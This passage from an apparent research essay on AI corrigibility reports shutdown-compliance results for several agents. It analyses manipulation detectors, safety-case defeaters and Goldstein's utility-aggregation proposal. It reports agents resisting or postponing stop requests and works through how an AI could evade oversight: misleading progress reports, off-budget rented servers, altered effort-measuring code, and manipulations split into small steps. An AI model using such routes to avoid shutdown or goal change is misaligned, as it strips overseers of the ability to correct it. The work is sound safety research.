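| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

By this standard, signatures still helped Qwen, Kimi and Fable 5, but less than the reported rates suggest. DeepSeek did much worse with them. Some of the missing stops may be formatting mistakes rather than resistance, because the system only registered answers given in a particular form. The difference may not matter to an operator who needs the agent to stop.

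The rules could also raise false alarms. In the recorded developer sessions, the plainest request, "Stop now, please", had the highest rate of non-compliance, at 2.7%. But in 46% of the non-compliant responses to this request that had a labelled reason, the model agreed to stop and then used the command for postponing. A rule based on both the explanation and the command would have classified these responses differently, but it would also have required a way to tell whether the explanation was true.

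A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate for Terminal-Bench was above 0.97 even before the shutdown request appeared. For the developer sessions, it was 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it. These estimates don't show whether the tested models recognised a test, but they are a reason not to assume that low rates on Terminal-Bench would carry over to ordinary use.

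Even a perfect score in these tests would be weak evidence against hidden manipulation. Each test begins after the stop request has arrived, and the system blocks any work the model proposes afterwards. The rules cover visible acts, such as refusing or issuing another command. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would count as fully compliant. The tests also don't check whether a model that agrees to stop has left a helper running.

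Biyani and colleagues suggest that future tests let agents influence whether and when a request is sent, for example by putting the shutdown mechanism where the agent can reach it. A simple rule could detect an agent that deleted the mechanism. To score an agent that sent its operator a misleading progress report, the researchers would need to know what an honest report would have contained and whether the operator would have stopped the agent after reading it.

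## How to make an assumed detector explicit

A researcher who can't yet build a manipulation detector can still state exactly what a proof requires of one. Turner wanted Holtman to flag his assumption about the button, and Hudson mentions a condition of the corrigibility transformation in a footnote. A flag or footnote alerts readers to an assumption but doesn't show how much depends on it. Five methods can show this, and they work best together because each can miss something.

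### Name the function

The simplest method is to write the detector as a named function, then state its inputs, who computes it and when. In the 2015 model, "the agent observes a press" becomes Press(o), where o is what the agent observes after its first action. If o is only the reading on the wire, readers can see at once that Press(o) won't detect deception.

It also matters who computes the function and when. If the agent computes it, a change to the agent's code may also change the detector. If a person computes it, the agent may be able to deceive her. A detector that runs before the agent acts can use only predictions. One that runs afterwards can use better evidence, but the harm may be irreversible.

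Thorstad partly makes the detector explicit by requiring an agent to accept shutdown requests "in circumstances C". If the agent has to decide whether C holds before it obeys, anyone writing a proof would have to specify what information the agent uses to decide.

Naming a function can make it look easier to compute than it is. Nayebi's function True, for example, takes one word to write in a formula, but its value depends on facts that the assistant can't see.

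### Let the agent choose the misses

The next method is to redo the proof with a detector that misses some tampering, and to let the agent choose what the detector misses. The agent's gain from a miss is the utility of its best undetected tampering minus the utility of its best honest action. If this gain is positive, the agent tampers, however rare the misses are. Nayebi's bound on failures uses worst-case error for the same reason.

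In the example based on the 2015 model, the default action was worth 8.5 with a shutdown reward of 7. The best imaginable manipulation would lower the chance of a press to zero without reducing the task utility of 10, so it would be worth 10. The agent can therefore gain at most 1.5 from a manipulation the detector misses. Designers can calculate this limit without listing methods of manipulation, and they can lower it by raising the shutdown reward. With a shutdown reward of 9, the default action is worth 9.5 and the limit falls to 0.5.

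This limit applies to the agent's gain and doesn't measure the harm to people. A gain of 0.5 may be enough to make an agent hide a fault that later kills someone. The calculation also assumes that the agent has the utility function in the model. An agent that learned some other goal in training might gain far more.

### Trace the paths to the detector

A causal diagram represents each variable as a point and draws an arrow from one to another if the first directly affects the second. To check a detector, a designer can trace every path from the agent's actions to the detector's input and to the code that computes it. For a shutdown button, the paths include:

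- action → progress report → operator's beliefs → decision → button → signal
- action → wire → signal
- action → agent's code → the function Press

Locking the code blocks only the last of these. For the self-modifying coding agent, an arrow from its software to the tool-use markers would have shown in advance that the agent could defeat the checking functions without modifying them.

Christiano and colleagues use a similar diagram, called a Bayes net, for the predictor in their vault example. It runs from the AI's actions to the video, through facts such as the diamond's position or the voltage on a wire.

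A diagram contains only the variables that somebody thought of, and leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable doesn't directly influence another. An arrow also doesn't show whether an influence is legitimate, since an honest report and a misleading one follow the same path through the diagram.

### Describe a world in which the proposal fails

Christiano and colleagues structured their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter. The breaker describes a world in which the training might fail, and the builder says what an honest reporter would do there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that the training would still produce the honest reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker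 must find another world. Otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal.

The breaker's world only has to be possible, not likely. In the usual test world, the predictor uses a Bayes net. A real network would be messier, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why that would make an honest reporter easier to train.

One round concerned imitative generalisation, a speculative method that searches for the change to people's model of the world that most improves their predictions. People would then use the new model to label training cases. The breaker described a case in which the best model for predicting video contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict what the camera would show but might no longer be able to say whether the diamond was there.

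The game is strict because a method that works on AI systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards with little warning. It is also quick because the players can reject a proposal without running an experiment. But a proposal that survives has been tested only against the worlds people thought of.

The rules also leave out some kinds of tampering. To win a round, the breaker must show that the predictor understood the question and gave a clearly wrong answer that it knew was wrong. The breaker often can't show this in borderline cases of manipulation.

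### List what would defeat each claim

In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for thinking that people can use a system safely for a particular purpose. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The argument divides a general claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly. Listing them under each claim shows how the case could fail.

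*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes defeaters, which challenge a claim, its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that operators will stop an agent whenever it misbehaves, and cites 50 successful drills. A report that operators ignored a fault last month challenges the claim, and a mistake in the drill records challenges the evidence. If the agent could recognise a drill, that challenges the step from the evidence to the claim, because even accurate records may then show little about real misbehaviour.

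In an example from the same paper, a developer claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. Three smaller claims cover the stages of the process, but they support the conclusion only with a side-claim that there are no delays between stages. The evidence for the last stage is a successful test of the emergency procedure, but evidence that staff won't follow it under pressure serves as a defeater.

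An assumed detector often works like a side-claim in a safety case. For example, Carey and Everitt's bridging assumption connects an agent's indifference about shutdown to the human's vigilance. A safety case that used this assumption would need to list its defeaters, such as the possibility that the agent lies because lying saves it work.

Safety cases also require high confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven components requires 99.3% confidence in every component. They treated the components as independent, which is too optimistic if an agent is looking for the weakest one. They also warn against circular arguments, and a safety case that uses "the detector flags all manipulation" as a premise may be one.

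A safety case can become a formality, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". They object to developers writing a safety case only when a system is ready for release. In their view, aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They also report Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

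A tidy argument may also leave out whatever doesn't fit. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking whether a case holds together only because its authors drew the system's boundary too narrowly. A case for a shutdown button could have this flaw if it included the wire but not the operator.

### The case for assuming a detector

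A paper can assume a perfect detector to show which problems would remain if somebody built one. The 2015 paper assumes that the agent reads its button correctly, and still proves that an indifferent agent will build disobedient successors. The assumption makes this result stronger, because it rules out a better sensor as a fix. Likewise, Christiano and colleagues assume that AI assistants will honestly teach people as much as they can, then argue that the reporter may still mislead those people.

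A positive result, such as a proof that an agent is safe with a perfect detector, applies only if somebody can build the detector. The result can still be useful because it gives people working on detectors a target while others work on incentives.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish a useful assumption, which helps people reason whether or not it is true, from a "felicitous falsehood", a deliberate inaccuracy that makes something easier to understand. Engineers can ignore friction when they calculate how a ball falls, but not when they design brakes. Similarly, assuming a perfect button sensor is reasonable in a study of incentives, but not in an argument that nobody can tamper with the button. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to be able to spot when an argument relies too heavily on such a falsehood.

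### Whether the detector contains the whole problem

The case against assuming a detector is that building one may require solving the whole problem. Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, raises a similar objection to designs in which an AI maximises human utility while remaining uncertain what that is. He calls this goal potentially "safety complete", meaning that teaching it to an AI would nearly finish the work of making AI safe, whether or not the AI accepted correction.

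We can test a proposal by supposing that someone has built its detector exactly as the proof requires, then replacing the rest of the proposal with a simple rule, such as blocking every plan the detector flags. If the detector and this rule solve the original problem, the proposal has only moved the difficulty into the detector.

Holtman's proposal does well on this test because his correction is needed even with a perfect button sensor. Without it, an agent with that sensor and a rule to stop when the signal arrives would still lobby people not to press the button. A penalty for manipulation does badly because designers with a perfect manipulation detector could block every manipulative plan and would not need the penalty.

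The reporter that Christiano and colleagues want to train is somewhere in between. They argue that answers to even the narrowest factual questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI. If so, a proposal that relies on such a reporter makes a very strong assumption. But the reporter's potential usefulness is also a reason to try to build one, and moving a difficulty into a detector is progress if the detector is easier to build than a direct solution.

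The result of the test depends on what counts as the original problem. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the goal as an agent that sees itself as its programmers do, as an unfinished system that may contain mistakes and ought to check with them before doing anything large or strange. A perfect tampering detector wouldn't give an agent this attitude. *Hard problem of corrigibility* suggests that a simple principle might, such as one in which an outside force can correct the agent's errors "if not manipulated or disassembled", but something would still have to detect whether that condition holds.

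### Utility aggregation

Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote *Shutdown-seeking AI*, designed his proposal to make an AI accept any change of goal, not only shutdown. He points out that switching off an AI that runs a hospital or an electricity grid could do too much harm. The proposal adapts the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's theory of choices that change what a person wants. An ordinary maximiser judges a new goal by its present one and usually refuses it. A utility aggregator instead averages the scores that its present and future goals give the outcome, with a weight on each.

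In Goldstein's example, an AI has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. If it keeps this goal, it will make another 500. Researchers offer it a goal under which each staple is worth 10 and paperclips are worth nothing. With that goal, it would make 500 staples.

| | Keep the paperclip goal | Switch to the staple goal |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the present goal | 1,000 | 500 |
| Score under the future goal | 1,000 | 5,000 |
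| Average with equal weights | 1,000 | 2,750 |

The aggregator accepts the offer only because the new goal is "sweeter", meaning the same amount of work earns a higher score. With equal weights, it would refuse unless each staple were worth more than 3.

Sweetening also gives the AI a reason to change its own goal, or to manipulate researchers into changing it. Goldstein suggests two remedies. One is to give sweeter goals less weight. If the future goal gives the outcome a score of X, the AI is indifferent to switching when the weight on its present goal is

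(X − 1,000) / (X − 500).

This is about 0.889 when a staple is worth 10, and about 0.990 when it is worth 100.

The other remedy is to penalise effort. If an action would take more than a set amount of effort, the AI judges that action only by its present goal. Goldstein expects that manipulating the researchers would take the AI more effort than accepting their offer.

### What the two detectors take in

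Each remedy relies on a detector, and naming the functions shows what they have in common.

| Detector | Input | Who computes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetening weight | Scores of the outcomes under the present and future goals | The AI, using the designers' formula | When it compares actions |
| Effort measure | Effort needed to perform the action | The AI, monitoring its own resources | When it compares actions |

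Neither input shows whether the researchers chose the change freely. Goldstein's first theorem extends the weighting to actions that only change the probability of a new goal. With two possible goals, these probabilities cancel, so the weight that makes the AI indifferent is the same whether the researchers offered the goal freely or the AI tricked them into offering it.

At that weight, the AI has no reason to accept a genuine offer, but at any lower weight it has a reason both to accept one and to manipulate researchers into making one. Since the weighting can't distinguish genuine offers from those obtained by manipulation, the effort measure must do so.

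The AI's gain from a miss has no upper limit unless designers cap the value of an item. If the AI finds a sweetened staple goal that still gets equal weight, it gains 1,750. If it can raise the value of its own paperclips to 10 without losing any production, the average is 5,500 and it gains 4,500. At 100 per paperclip, it gains 49,500. Small errors in the weight matter too. The draft gives the weight for the 100-point staple as .98 instead of 0.990, and at exactly 0.98 the AI would gain 490 by switching.

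In reply to a comment on the draft, Goldstein agreed that his AI can be seen as maximising a single, complicated utility function. The AI would therefore choose the sweetened goal for which the weighting was furthest off.

A causal diagram shows several paths from the AI's actions to these inputs. If designers set the weight assuming 500 staples, but the AI finds a way to make 600, switching is worth about 1,111 and the AI is no longer indifferent. The AI could also keep its measured effort low by running calculations on a rented server or altering the code that measures effort. Goldstein concedes that the penalty won't work if the AI can change its own goal with little effort. When a commenter asked how to measure effort, he suggested counting either computation or basic actions, and called both ideas "sketchy".

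### A report that takes no extra effort

A breaker could describe the following world. The designers choose a weight that makes switching to staples worth 1,100, so that the AI will accept a genuine offer. Every week the AI writes a report, always comparing several drafts. One draft leaves out a fault in the staple machine, and this omission makes the researchers 1 percentage point more likely to offer the staple goal. The draft takes no more computation than the others, so the effort penalty doesn't apply. It is worth an extra 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the AI, as much as another paperclip, so the AI sends it.

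Goldstein anticipates manipulation of this kind, which he calls "low grade". He proposes using both remedies together, so that a slightly better chance of a new goal isn't worth even a small sacrifice. This works if manipulation requires some sacrifice. The AI wouldn't give up two paperclips to send the misleading draft, but it has to send some report anyway, and sending the misleading one takes nothing away from its work.

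He also replies to the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Searching for actions just below the effort limit itself takes effort, so the penalty should discourage the search too. This is an advantage over a penalty for manipulation, because the AI would have less reason to look for gaps. But the draft defines effort as what an action takes to perform, and it isn't clear how that would include the planning beforehand. In the breaker's world, the AI doesn't need a special search, because it compares drafts as part of its job.

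An AI could also divide a large manipulation into small steps. Suppose the limit is 100 units of effort per action, and a plan to mislead the researchers takes 1,000. The AI can carry it out in 20 actions of 50 units each. Goldstein notices that chains of actions cause inconsistent decisions, and suggests adding up their limits when the AI evaluates them as a series. The limit for 20 actions is then 2,000, so the whole 1,000-unit plan counts as low effort.

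A safety case for the proposal would need a side-claim that manipulating researchers always takes more effort than accepting a genuine offer. The misleading report is a defeater for this claim, and the rented server is a defeater for any evidence from the effort measure. The measure can also raise false alarms. If installing a new goal required the AI to take part in a long retraining run, accepting the offer could count as a high-effort action. The AI would then judge the offer by its present goal and refuse staples because 500 is less than 1,000.

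The sweetening weight does well on the test of whether a detector contains the whole problem, because an ordinary maximiser with a perfect measure of sweetness would still refuse the staple goal. Aggregation therefore contributes something. The effort measure is more doubtful, because it substitutes for a detector that could tell whether the researchers had chosen the change freely. If designers had that detector, and it also recognised attempts to block a change, they could reject every plan it flagged and would hardly need aggregation.
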